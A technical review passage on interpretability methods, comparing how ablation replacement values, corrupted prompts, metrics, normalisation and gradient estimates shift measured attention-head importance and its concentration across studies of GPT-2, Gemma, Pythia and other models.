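Li and Janson's search for a* starts from the mean. If it stops before reaching the true minimum, the measured optimal gap is too large and the excess is too small.

### Six replacement values on one task

The experiment covered 156 components of GPT-2 small (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) on the indirect object task. Li and Janson computed the averages over 20,000 prompts and learned the optimal constants, both separately for each token position. Their sixth method, counterfactual mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over the prompts with altered names.

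| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | The same share, from the average gaps | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 6.0% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 8.6% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 6.3% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 8.5% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 1 |
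| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 100% | 0.907 |

For half of the components, avoidable damage made up at least 89% of the gap under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation, and 82% under resampling. Optimal ablation deletes more information than counterfactual ablation, because the counterfactual prompt keeps the original sentence structure, yet optimal ablation did slightly less damage to the median component. Counterfactual ablation must therefore do some spoofing, presumably because the inserted names contradict the names that other heads still carry.

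Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the components, with 1 meaning the same order. Li and Janson compare the other methods with counterfactual ablation because they consider it the best of the older methods when a suitable altered prompt exists. Optimal ablation had the highest correlation with it and zero ablation the lowest. Mean and resample ablation had equal correlations with it, but their rankings may still differ from each other.

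The correlation also counts all 156 components equally. If most of them have little to do with the task, the 0.590 for zero ablation could come mainly from changes in their order. We can't tell from the correlation whether the same five heads would rank highest under both methods.

Comparing only the top-scoring heads also makes the result depend on how ties are treated. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads to predict steps in formal proofs. They compared the top ten heads of an ordinary model with the top ten of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose among tied heads, and much less when the choice was random.

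For example, suppose only five of the 1,024 heads in each model have a nonzero score, and the two groups of five have no head in common. A rule that fills the other five places in each top ten with the lowest-numbered tied heads would pick nearly the same heads both times, giving an overlap of about five out of ten. If ties were broken at random, the expected overlap would be close to zero. The same rule could also make two replacement values seem to agree on a model's top heads.

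### Whether the scores become more or less concentrated

Li and Janson's averages are some evidence that removing spoofing makes scores less concentrated. When optimal ablation replaces counterfactual ablation, the median component keeps 88.9% of its gap, but the average gap falls by 88%. This is possible only if large gaps shrink by a much larger fraction than small ones. The half of the components that keep at least 88.9% of their gaps can hold at most 13% of the counterfactual total, because otherwise their remaining gaps would exceed the optimal total. The other half therefore holds at least 87% of the counterfactual total, and its gaps mostly disappear. The comparisons with zero, mean and resample ablation support the same conclusion, since the share calculated from the averages is always lower than the median share.

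For attention heads, however, the direction can't be determined from these numbers. The 156 components include the MLP blocks, and Li and Janson don't report each head's score. The counterfactual gaps add up to about 4.6 and the optimal gaps to about 0.55. If a single MLP block accounted for 4.0 of that 4.6 and nearly all of its gap was spoofing, the remaining components would total about 0.6 with the counterfactual replacement and up to 0.55 with the optimal one, so the heads' scores might have hardly changed. Their code is public, so it would take little work to drop the 12 MLP blocks and compute the top share and participation ratio for the 144 heads under each replacement.

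Li and Janson's experiment on factual recall points to the opposite conclusion. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restores some of the model's original activations and measures how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns. The usual corruption adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. Li and Janson instead replaced those embeddings with an optimal constant.

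They compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL by restoring five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. With noise, the most effective group recovered 20.2% of the probability, about 3 times the 7.0% average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23. With the optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, a ratio of about 25. In this experiment, noise obscured how concentrated the effect was by giving nearly every layer a small positive score.

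Part of the higher peak may come from tuning, because Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each group of layers to make that group's restoration work as well as possible. They tested the constants on held-out prompts, which limits this advantage. Tuning also doesn't easily explain why the middle layers' scores fell.

In the same experiment, changing the replacement value made credit less concentrated across token positions, although it had made credit more concentrated across attention layers. When Li and Janson restored MLP layers instead, the subject's last token seemed especially important under noise. Restoring that position alone recovered 19.3%, which was 57% of the 33.8% recovered by restoring all of the subject's tokens. Under optimal ablation, restoring the last token recovered 11.1%, which was 32% of the 35.2% recovered by restoring all of them.

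Li and Janson's tests of whole circuits support the view that a model's behaviour is concentrated in a small part of it. A circuit here is a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of a given size under each replacement value. With 1,000 edges kept, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. A small part of the model reproduces more of its behaviour when the rest isn't sending misleading signals. These tests show which edges are enough when all the others are ablated together, so they don't determine the distribution of single-head scores.

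### A one-head explanation in Gemma-2-2B

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, showed the most extreme disagreement between zero and mean ablation. One person ran it on a home graphics card and tested only one layer of one model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to repeated tokens in sequences such as A B … A, where an induction head would predict B next. The experimenter ablated heads in the same layer one at a time and measured how the feature's activation changed on 2,000 such sequences.

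| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly raises the feature, and removing any of the other heads doesn't lower it either. The absolute changes across these four heads add up to 26 percentage points instead of 88, and the top head is now head 2 instead of head 3. The top share would hide this collapse because it falls only from 65% to 54%.

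Head 3 may still contribute to the feature. The experimenter averaged its output over the same kind of sequences, and every one of them contains a repetition. If head 3 signals that a token has occurred before, that signal is part of its average, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the indirect object task by averaging over sentences with three different names.

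The feature's mechanism also makes small mean-ablation effects likely. The feature reads the residual stream along one fixed direction, and with a fixed readout the average mean-ablation score is zero for every head. The feature doesn't fit this case exactly, because it has a threshold and an MLP block comes between it and the head. Still, zero ablation may have removed too much here and mean ablation too little. Replacing head 3's output with its average over similar sequences without a repetition would be a better test, since it would preserve what the head always outputs while removing its response to the repeat.

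The two methods did agree about another feature, which seemed to respond to repeated phrasing. Ablating head 6 reduced it by about 30% under both methods, so a constant output is unlikely to explain head 6's effect, though it remains a plausible explanation for head 3's.

### Mean against resample ablation

Since mean and resample ablation both remove only the varying part of a component's output, any difference between them must come from what they insert. Miller and colleagues compared them on the indirect object circuit of Wang and colleagues. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured faithfulness as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% with mean ablation. In Miller and colleagues' tests, resampling gave systematically lower percentages, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated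 whole components, not edges.

They also found that faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. This connects the two methods. An average over n prompts still contains some of those prompts' particular information, and in the linear case of the previous section the squared effect of a replacement is

σ² · (1 + 1/n)

With n = 1, this is resampling, and the squared effect is 2σ². As n grows, it approaches mean ablation, and the squared effect falls toward σ². Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template, which would leave the squared effect 14% above this limit. Two studies that both report "mean ablation" can therefore get different results because one averaged over more prompts.

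The clearest example of resampling inserting false information is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, another language model, that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When mean ablation removes the information about the athlete, the model is right 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Under resampling it is right 0% of the time, because the inserted activations point to a specific wrong sport. The 33-point difference comes entirely from the replacement, so the 0% score is not stronger evidence that the ablated components matter.

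How much resample and mean ablation differ depends on the prompts. Li and Janson's indirect object prompts come from several sentence templates, so a resampled activation may come from a different word and position in another sentence. Their other task, Greater-Than, uses a single template, "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the model should continue with a later year. On the indirect object task, the best circuits they compared had a loss of 1.779 under resampling and 0.264 under mean ablation, a ratio of nearly 7. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.056 and 0.033, a ratio of 1.7. Agreement between the two methods on a task with one template is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on varied text.

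These circuit results don't directly show how resampling would change head scores. If resampling exaggerates the damage from every head by the same factor, the top share stays the same. The top share rises if the leading heads carry the most specific false information, such as a wrong name, and falls if many minor heads disrupt the sentence's grammar. Both effects are possible in the indirect object task because its templates vary.

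### Which replacement value is right

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value helps determine what task the circuit has to perform. For the indirect object task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should only select the right name, given that a name comes next.

Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". The connection from the input to the model's one active head carries information that the program uses only to determine positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling this connection changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys the information. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit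 by zeroing but searched for it by resampling, and three search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and had all three algorithms search over edges, each recovered it perfectly.

This answer explains disagreements between zero and mean ablation well. In the Gemma experiment, the feature may depend on the constant part of head 3's output but not on how the output varies, in which case both results are correct. It also explains why the choice of reference prompts matters. A mean over ordinary web text would no longer preserve the expectation that a name comes next, so mean ablation would measure something closer to what Miller and colleagues say zero ablation measures.

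But the idea that the method defines the task doesn't explain the difference between mean and resample ablation well. When the two use the same reference prompts, they delete the same information, so they set the model the same task. The wrong sport in the Pythia test also isn't part of any task that the researchers meant to study. Taken too far, the idea would make every score correct by definition, while spoofing gives a reason to call some scores worse than others.

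Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is, "in a certain sense, a canonical choice" for measuring a component's importance. Their proof supports this if importance means how well the model could perform without the component, but it doesn't show which components the model actually uses. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference on every prompt, and head C adds 1. A backup head B adds 3 if A's output takes a particular value, and nothing otherwise. If A's mean output doesn't trigger B, mean ablation of A lowers the logit difference by 3 and gives A 75% of the total score. Optimal ablation can replace A's output with the value that triggers B, so A scores zero and C gets 100%. The scores are now more concentrated, but on the wrong head for explaining how the model normally performs the task. With several heads like C, the same failure would make the scores less concentrated.

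Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may draw on mechanisms that the model didn't previously use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Backup mechanisms are more likely than this argument suggests, since Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task itself.

Their test with random circuits is a stronger defence. If the learned constants could create the behaviour from nothing, random sets of edges should also perform well under optimal ablation, but they don't. On the indirect object task, random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 and the optimised circuit had 0.176, about a fifteenth as much. This rules out the constants creating the behaviour from nothing, but it doesn't show that optimal ablation is unusually good at telling circuits apart, because the ratio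 of random to optimised loss was 17 for mean ablation and 22 for counterfactual ablation. The test also provides little evidence about a real backup head, which a random circuit would probably leave out.

Choosing an optimal constant also involves a decision about the task. Li and Janson allowed a different constant at each token position in their single-component experiment, but used one constant for all positions in their circuit experiments. In the compiled transformer, separate constants could supply the positional information and make the connection appear unimportant, while a single constant would delete that information and make the connection appear necessary. Optimal ablation finds the least harmful constant once researchers have decided what the constant may encode, and Miller and colleagues want them to state that decision.

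The case for zero ablation is that it tests whether the model still works without a head's output. Li and Janson's results show that this is a poor guide to what information the head carries. The objection that zero lies outside a head's normal range also applies to the alternatives. Li and Janson point out that a network's components are so closely related that almost any replacement produces a combination that never occurs naturally. Whether a replacement is suitable depends on how later layers process it. Zero would be a good choice if later layers processed it as "no information" because components had been randomly switched off during training. Such training would also tend to spread the model's work over more components, so the scores would probably become less concentrated because the model itself had changed.

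Park and colleagues set roughly five to ten heads to zero at a time (zero ablation) in two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. "Reasoning heads" are heads that appeared in the model's circuits only after training on reasoning. One of the other two sets came from circuits specific to the original model, and the other came from circuits for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. AIME 2024 and AMC are mathematics competitions, and the scores are percentages.

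| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original-model heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Zero ablation does distinguish between sets of heads in the smaller model, but it singles out the TriviaQA heads, whose removal also brought scores on the study's two other benchmarks to zero. A model that can no longer solve any problem has probably lost something it needs for all text, such as a constant offset. By comparison, removing the reasoning heads had a tiny effect on AIME 2024, lowering the score from 30.0 to 26.6, or one question out of 30. In the larger model, removing those heads raised the score by four questions. Park and colleagues treat a change in performance after ablation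 as strong causal evidence that the heads form a critical part of the reasoning circuit. These results don't support that claim for AIME 2024, and a replacement value isn't better merely because it produces larger differences.

Zero ablation remains the right test for someone who plans to delete heads from a model and change nothing else. If they can also add a constant to the layer in place of the deleted head, the optimal gap is the better test, because the modified model would include that constant.

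To show that a few heads carry out a task, researchers need a replacement that removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. Counterfactual ablation does this well when a suitable altered prompt exists, such as one that swaps names. Li and Janson give cases where it doesn't work well. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position, so the replacement activations no longer line up with the words. For prompts like these, optimal ablation is a reasonable substitute if researchers also check whether the chosen constant has activated a backup head.

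## Experiments that change the corrupted prompt, the metric or the normalisation

Activation patching takes its replacement values from an altered prompt, so the choice of that prompt partly determines which heads can get a nonzero score. If a head's output is the same on both prompts, copying it from one run to the other changes nothing, and the head scores exactly zero even if the model can't do the task without it.

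### What a prompt pair can credit

When the metric is linear in the head's output, the patching score is

s = w(x) · (h(x) − h(x′))

where w(x) is again the readout vector. Take the indirect object prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One way to corrupt it is to swap the second "John" for "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Another is to use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The table shows whether a head's output differs between the clean prompt and each corrupted one, depending on what the head contributes.

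| What the head contributes | Swap | Three unrelated names |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, or the fact that a name comes next | Same | Same |
| Names in the opening clause | Same | Different |
| The fact that some name has occurred twice | Same | Different |
| Which name has occurred twice | Different | Different |
| The answer, copied to the end of the sentence | Different | Different |

The second row is the same under the swap because the model processes tokens from left to right, and the two prompts are identical until the changed name. Suppose the model needs one head of each kind, and losing any one head's information would lower the metric by 1. Four heads can get nonzero scores with three unrelated names, but only two can with the swap, so the top share rises from 25% to 50%.

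A narrow prompt pair can also hide concentration. Suppose one head with an effect of 4 signals only that some name has been repeated, and ten heads with an effect of 1 each identify the name. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, the first head has 29% of the total. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names instead, a name is still repeated, so the first head scores zero and the other ten have 10% each.

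For a head to receive a score, its output must differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, and that difference must also affect the metric. Suppose a researcher replaces only the two names in the opening clause, giving "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", and then restores the clean output of one head at a time. Restoring a head can bring back "Mary" only if the head's clean output carries that name itself. Steering later heads away from "John" isn't enough, because "Mary" is no longer in the prompt for them to copy.

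Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested both of these corruptions on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by role. Name movers copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and negative name movers make it less likely. S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, while duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition. The table lists the heads whose effect on the logit difference was more than two standard deviations from the mean, with the layer number before the dot.

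| Names replaced | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Both names in the opening clause | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Only three of the nine heads are in both rows. The first corruption picks out an induction head, three S-inhibition heads and one name mover. The second picks out all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads, as expected if only heads that carry the name can restore it.

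The first corruption could also have given high scores to name movers 9.6 and 10.0, because it changes their outputs. They probably scored below the threshold because restoring an S-inhibition head redirects several name movers at once, while restoring a name mover brings back only its own contribution. The number of detected heads fell from seven to five, but this is weak evidence about concentration because the threshold depends on the spread of the scores. The result clearly shows that different heads stand out when the corruption changes, but not whether the top share rose or fell.

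### The case for a narrow pair

Researchers often choose clean and corrupted prompts that differ in few ways, to isolate one computation from everything else the model does with the text. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda defend the logit difference because it leaves out heads that raise the logits of all names equally.

This is a good reason to use a narrow pair of prompts, as long as the claim is limited to the contrast between them. Replacing the names in the opening clause supports the claim that three helpful heads stand out for carrying the answer's name to the end. The other corruption picks out S-inhibition heads in the same model on the same task, so the result doesn't support the broader claim that three heads perform the task.

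The greater-than task has the same limit. Zhang and Nanda changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01, so "from the year 1745 to the year 17" became "from the year 1701 to the year 17". Both prompts have the same century, so a head that only copies "17" scores zero, even though the model needs the century to write a sensible year.

Several narrow prompt pairs can separate computations that a broad pair would mix. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two altered prompts to study multiple-choice questions. One changes the symbol attached to the correct answer and the other changes the answer's content. The paper notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Zhang and Nanda likewise recommend corrupting different tokens where the prompt allows it.

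### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways to corrupt the same tokens. One replaces them with similar tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The other adds noise to their embeddings, as in causal tracing, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

Noise and token replacement differed most in MLP layers. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which was not noticeable under token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with token replacement. When they restored one layer at a time, neither corruption gave a strong peak in the middle layers.

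Arithmetic prompts in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave the opposite result. For addition and subtraction, token replacement produced a concentration up to 4 times sharper than noise did, while for multiplication the two corruptions nearly matched. Noise therefore doesn't always distort concentration in the same direction, and a higher peak doesn't necessarily mean a higher share.

For attention heads, noise mostly made the results less clear. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with logit difference as the metric, five heads passed the threshold under token replacement and eight under noise; three passed under both. Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as showing little localisation, whereas replacement gave a few clear heads.

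The results were similar in a four-layer model that fills in the names of function arguments in Python documentation. When each head was counted separately at each token position, seven head-position pairs passed under replacement and 14 under noise. But heads 3.0 and 3.6 passed under both corruptions and all three metrics, and they usually had the largest effects. An earlier study found that these two heads move the argument's name to the end of the prompt. In this model, the choice of corruption affected the results for the supporting heads much more than for the leading ones.

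Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, and they offer three pieces of tentative evidence from the indirect object task. The name movers direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on clean prompts, but under noise they direct 0.26 to it and 0.21 to the repeated name. This evidence is the weakest of the three, because we would also expect a nearly even split from a model that had only lost the information about which name was repeated.

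Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave more convincing evidence. Under token replacement, it brought the logit difference back to 1.04 of its clean value on the normalised scale, but under noise only to 0.49. Noise must have damaged something else that these heads depend on, which lowered their scores. As a third piece of evidence, head 0.10, which normally helps by detecting the repeated name, appeared harmful under noise when the metric was probability or KL divergence.

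### Whether the concentration changes, or only the heads

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, with different prompts and answer tokens. The prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, and ask for one of two words, neither of which is correct. The researchers measured how much the logit difference between the two words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. A search then selected up to 12 heads that together account for this change. The table shows the results for four orderings of the same symbols.

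| Order of the symbols | Change in logit difference | Heads selected | Change removed by zeroing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 91% |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 66% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 92% |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 87% |

Depending on the order of the symbols, the effect seems to come from one head or from more than twelve. Part of this contrast comes from the size of the effect. The single head removes about 0.22 from the logit difference, which is 91% of the effect only because the effect is so small. The twelve heads remove about 1.29, or 0.11 each on average. Patching the twelve heads also reproduced 96% of the effect when all Bs came first, while patching the single head reproduced only 13% of the effect when all Cs came first.

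Changing the answer words affected which heads were selected more than how many. Across seven pairs of words, the average number of heads stayed between 4.5 and 7.5. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the heads selected for two pairs as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads. The overlap with the reference pair, "various/successful", was 0.61 for "yes/no", 0.39 for "A/B" and 0.24 for "cat/dog". Zeroing the heads selected for the reference pair removed 38% of the "cat/dog" effect, while zeroing those selected for "cat/dog" itself removed 64%.

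The stable number of heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search could select at most 12. The search also chose heads for their joint effect, so the result doesn't show what share of the total single-head score belongs to the top heads. But it shows that a small set of heads found with one pair of answer words may have much less influence on another pair.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for ESM-3, a language model trained on proteins. The study corrupted repeated stretches of protein sequence in four ways, including masking and permutation, and found a circuit with each. It concludes that the choice of corruption affected how compact the circuit was more than it affected the underlying mechanism. If so, two studies using different corruptions could both describe the same mechanism correctly but disagree about how concentrated it is.

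Studies of edges also find large differences, although there are many more edges than heads and their scores may be less stable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran attribution patching on the indirect object task with only the names changed, to test whether details that should be irrelevant affect it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing both the patching method and the way of combining prompts left an overlap of only 0.086 between circuits in a Llama model, so the result can't be attributed to either change alone.

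### Changing only the metric

The choice of metric matters more for some prompt pairs than for others. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name in the indirect object task, the same seven heads passed the threshold under logit difference and KL divergence, and six of them passed under probability. When they replaced the two names in the opening clause, the metrics disagreed much more.

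| Metric | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Probability | 9.9 | None |

Under probability, a behaviour with three helpful heads appears to depend on one. A likely reason is that the right name is absent from the corrupted prompt, so its probability starts close to zero. With three unrelated names, where the right name is also absent, Zhang and Nanda measured an average of 0.0005. Near zero, the probability grows almost exponentially with the logit:

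change in p ≈ p₀ · (e^(change in logit) − 1)

If three heads raise the logit by 3, 2 and 1, their effects on the probability are in the ratio 19.1 to 6.4 to 1.7, and the leading head's share of the total rises from 50% to 70%. The harmful heads go undetected under probability because of the same floor that hid head 11.10 in the earlier example. With three unrelated names, neither harmful head passed the threshold under probability, but both did under the logit difference.

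This result adds an experimental case to the earlier four-head example, in which changing only the metric changed the top share. The metric had a milder effect in the greater-than task. Under token replacement, five heads passed for logit difference, five for KL divergence and three for probability. Those three heads, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, also passed for the other two metrics.

Effects were also more concentrated across token positions under probability than under logit difference. In the factual-recall experiment on MLP layers, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under logit difference, which gives the last token 81% and 55% of the combined total. With noise, its shares were 64% and 43%, so the last token had most of the combined total only under probability.

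The choice between KL divergence and a difference in logits or probabilities seems to matter less. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice made no qualitative difference to its conclusions. In Pythia-160M, however, rounding turned very small probabilities into exact zeros, which made the KL divergence infinite.

Rounding can also affect small but finite scores. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examined the scores of individual edges and found errors mainly in scores below about 0.000001. These errors changed which minor edges passed a threshold but had little effect on the ranking of the largest edges. Errors this small should hardly change the top share, although they can change the number of edges that appear to matter.

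*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that different combinations of metric and corruption detect different parts of the indirect object circuit, and that none recovers all of it. But an undetected head doesn't necessarily have a score of zero, and one just below the threshold may still hold a substantial share of the total.

### What the score is divided by

As the earlier calculations showed, a divisor can change the top share only if it varies between prompts or between heads.

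In Miller and colleagues' faithfulness tests of the indirect object circuit, averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher results than averaging the numerators and divisors separately before dividing. Some prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the divisor, the full model's logit difference, was close to zero. These scores are for a whole circuit, but per-prompt ratios for single heads have the same weakness.

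An arithmetic metric combines both kinds of varying divisor. Stolfo and colleagues designed it to credit a component for raising the right answer's probability, p, and lowering the wrong answer's, q:

½ · [(p patched − p corrupted) / p corrupted + (q corrupted − q patched) / q patched]

Zhang and Nanda used this metric on MLP layers in GPT-J and found an extremely pronounced peak under token replacement. They attribute it to the first divisor, which is usually tiny because the corrupted prompt makes the right answer very unlikely. Dividing by such a small number magnifies the gaps between layers. This makes the peak higher, but it can't by itself give a layer a larger share, because on any one prompt the divisor is the same for every layer. Averaging over prompts can change the shares, because the divisor varies between prompts and those where the right answer was least likely dominate the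 average.

The second divisor can distort the shares even on a single prompt, because it depends on which layer the researcher patched. If one patch lowers the wrong answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 and another lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05, the drops are 0.25 and 0.45, but dividing each drop by the probability after patching gives 1 and 9. In Zhang and Nanda's results, the first term usually dominated, so this effect was probably small.

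Dividing every head's score by the same number doesn't change each head's share of the total, but it can still make the scores misleading. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that separates jets of particles produced by top quarks from background jets. They corrupted each jet by replacing its particles with another jet's, then restored one head at a time. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the clean jets and 0.089 on the corrupted ones, so they divided the scores by the difference, −0.068.

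Rai and Ganguly interpret one head's score of +4.25 as recovery of most of the signal that separates the two classes. Restoring that head moved the logit difference from 0.089 to about −0.20, well past the clean average of 0.021. That average presumably includes both classes, whose signals nearly cancel, since top jets alone average about 3.7. The score is poor evidence of recovery because it divides the change by the gap between the clean and corrupted values, which is only 0.068.

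The shares are more informative. In the six-head circuit, the leading head had 32% of the absolute total. When Rai and Ganguly used a milder corruption that exchanged whole jets, its score fell to 3.78, but its share was 33%. The effective number of heads was 4.7 with the first corruption and 4.5 with the second, so the apparent concentration changed little. Rai and Ganguly attribute the lower scores to a smaller divisor, but a smaller divisor would raise them. They also tried Gaussian noise, which reversed the divisor's sign, so the same raw change would have counted as harm instead of recovery.

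A divisor that differs from head to head can change the ranking directly. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, looked for heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B whose outputs differ between correct and wrong responses. For each head, Sadasivan averaged the outputs in each group and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. He then projected every output onto that direction and calculated Cohen's d:

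d = difference between the group means / standard deviation within the groups

The top heads had d values above 1.3, which normally counts as a very large effect. But their average outputs for correct and wrong responses pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.96 and 0.998. Sadasivan concluded that d was large because the outputs varied very little along the chosen direction, so a tiny difference was divided by an even smaller spread. For example, a head with a difference of 0.013 and a spread of 0.01 has a d of 1.3, so it ranks above a head with a difference of 1 and a spread of 2, which has a d of only 0.5.

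The near-parallel averages don't prove that the groups are inseparable, as Sadasivan also claims. A head with a large constant output would have nearly parallel averages even if a small part of its output reliably distinguished correct from wrong responses. If a d of 1.3 held up on new responses and the projections were roughly Gaussian, the projections would put a random correct response and a random wrong one in the right order about 82% of the time. The similarity does show the difference is small compared with the head's whole output, so d is a poor guide to how much the head matters.

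Choosing the direction from the same responses that it is then tested on can inflate d further. With n responses in each group and equal, independent noise in each of k dimensions, pure noise gives

d ≈ √(2k/n)

With 128 dimensions and 150 responses per group, this is about 1.3, so a score of that size needs checking on responses that were not used to choose the direction.

The interventions give a stronger reason to doubt that these heads matter. Ranking heads by Cohen's d selected the same group as a simpler ranking by change in output size. Sadasivan scaled down the heads chosen by the simpler ranking and measured how appropriately the model expressed uncertainty. This seemed to improve in one run, but got worse in a rerun with a different random seed.

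## Gradient estimates compared with exact interventions

In large models, researchers often estimate head scores from gradients instead of running an intervention for each head. The estimate depends on the same replacement value, prompt pair and metric as the exact intervention, and it adds approximation error. Researchers measure this error by running the exact intervention on the same heads and comparing the two sets of scores.

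### What the linear approximation leaves out

Let δ = h(x′) − h(x) be the change that patching makes to a head's output. A Taylor expansion of the metric around the clean output gives

m(x; h(x′)) = m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the head's output changes. The head score is m(x) − m(x; h(x′)), so

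s = −∇m(x) · δ − ½ δᵀHδ − remainder

The first term is attribution patching, since −δ is h(x) − h(x′). The other two terms are its error.

If the metric is linear in the head's output, H is zero and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, doubling δ doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error, so the relative error roughly doubles. All else being equal, estimates are least reliable for the heads whose outputs differ most between the two prompts, and these are often the heads that matter most for the behaviour.

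### A saturated softmax

A head converts its attention scores into attention weights with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. When only one score u varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The sigmoid is steep near u = 0 and nearly flat at both ends, where it is saturated. Its gradient in these flat regions is near zero even when a large change in u would have a large effect.

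Suppose that patching head A moves an attention score in a later head from 5 to −5, and patching head B moves a score in a different later head from 0 to −10. The metric is the sum of the two resulting attention weights. Patching A lowers the first weight from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of 0.987, and patching B lowers the second from 0.5 to almost zero, a change of 0.500. Head A therefore accounts for 66% of the total change and head B for 34%.

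The slope of the sigmoid is weight × (1 − weight). For A, the slope is 0.0066 at the start, so the gradient estimate for a change of 10 is only 0.066. For B, the slope is 0.25, so the estimate is 2.5, although a weight that starts at 0.5 can't fall by more than 0.5. B's share of the total rises from 34% with exact interventions to 97% with gradient estimates. The gradient estimates therefore make the effects look much more concentrated than they are, and they rank B first even though A has the larger effect.

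Saturation can also hide concentration. If head B is replaced with ten heads that each have a linear effect of 0.05, head A's true share is still 66%, but its estimated share is 12%, barely above the 9% that each of eleven equal heads would have.

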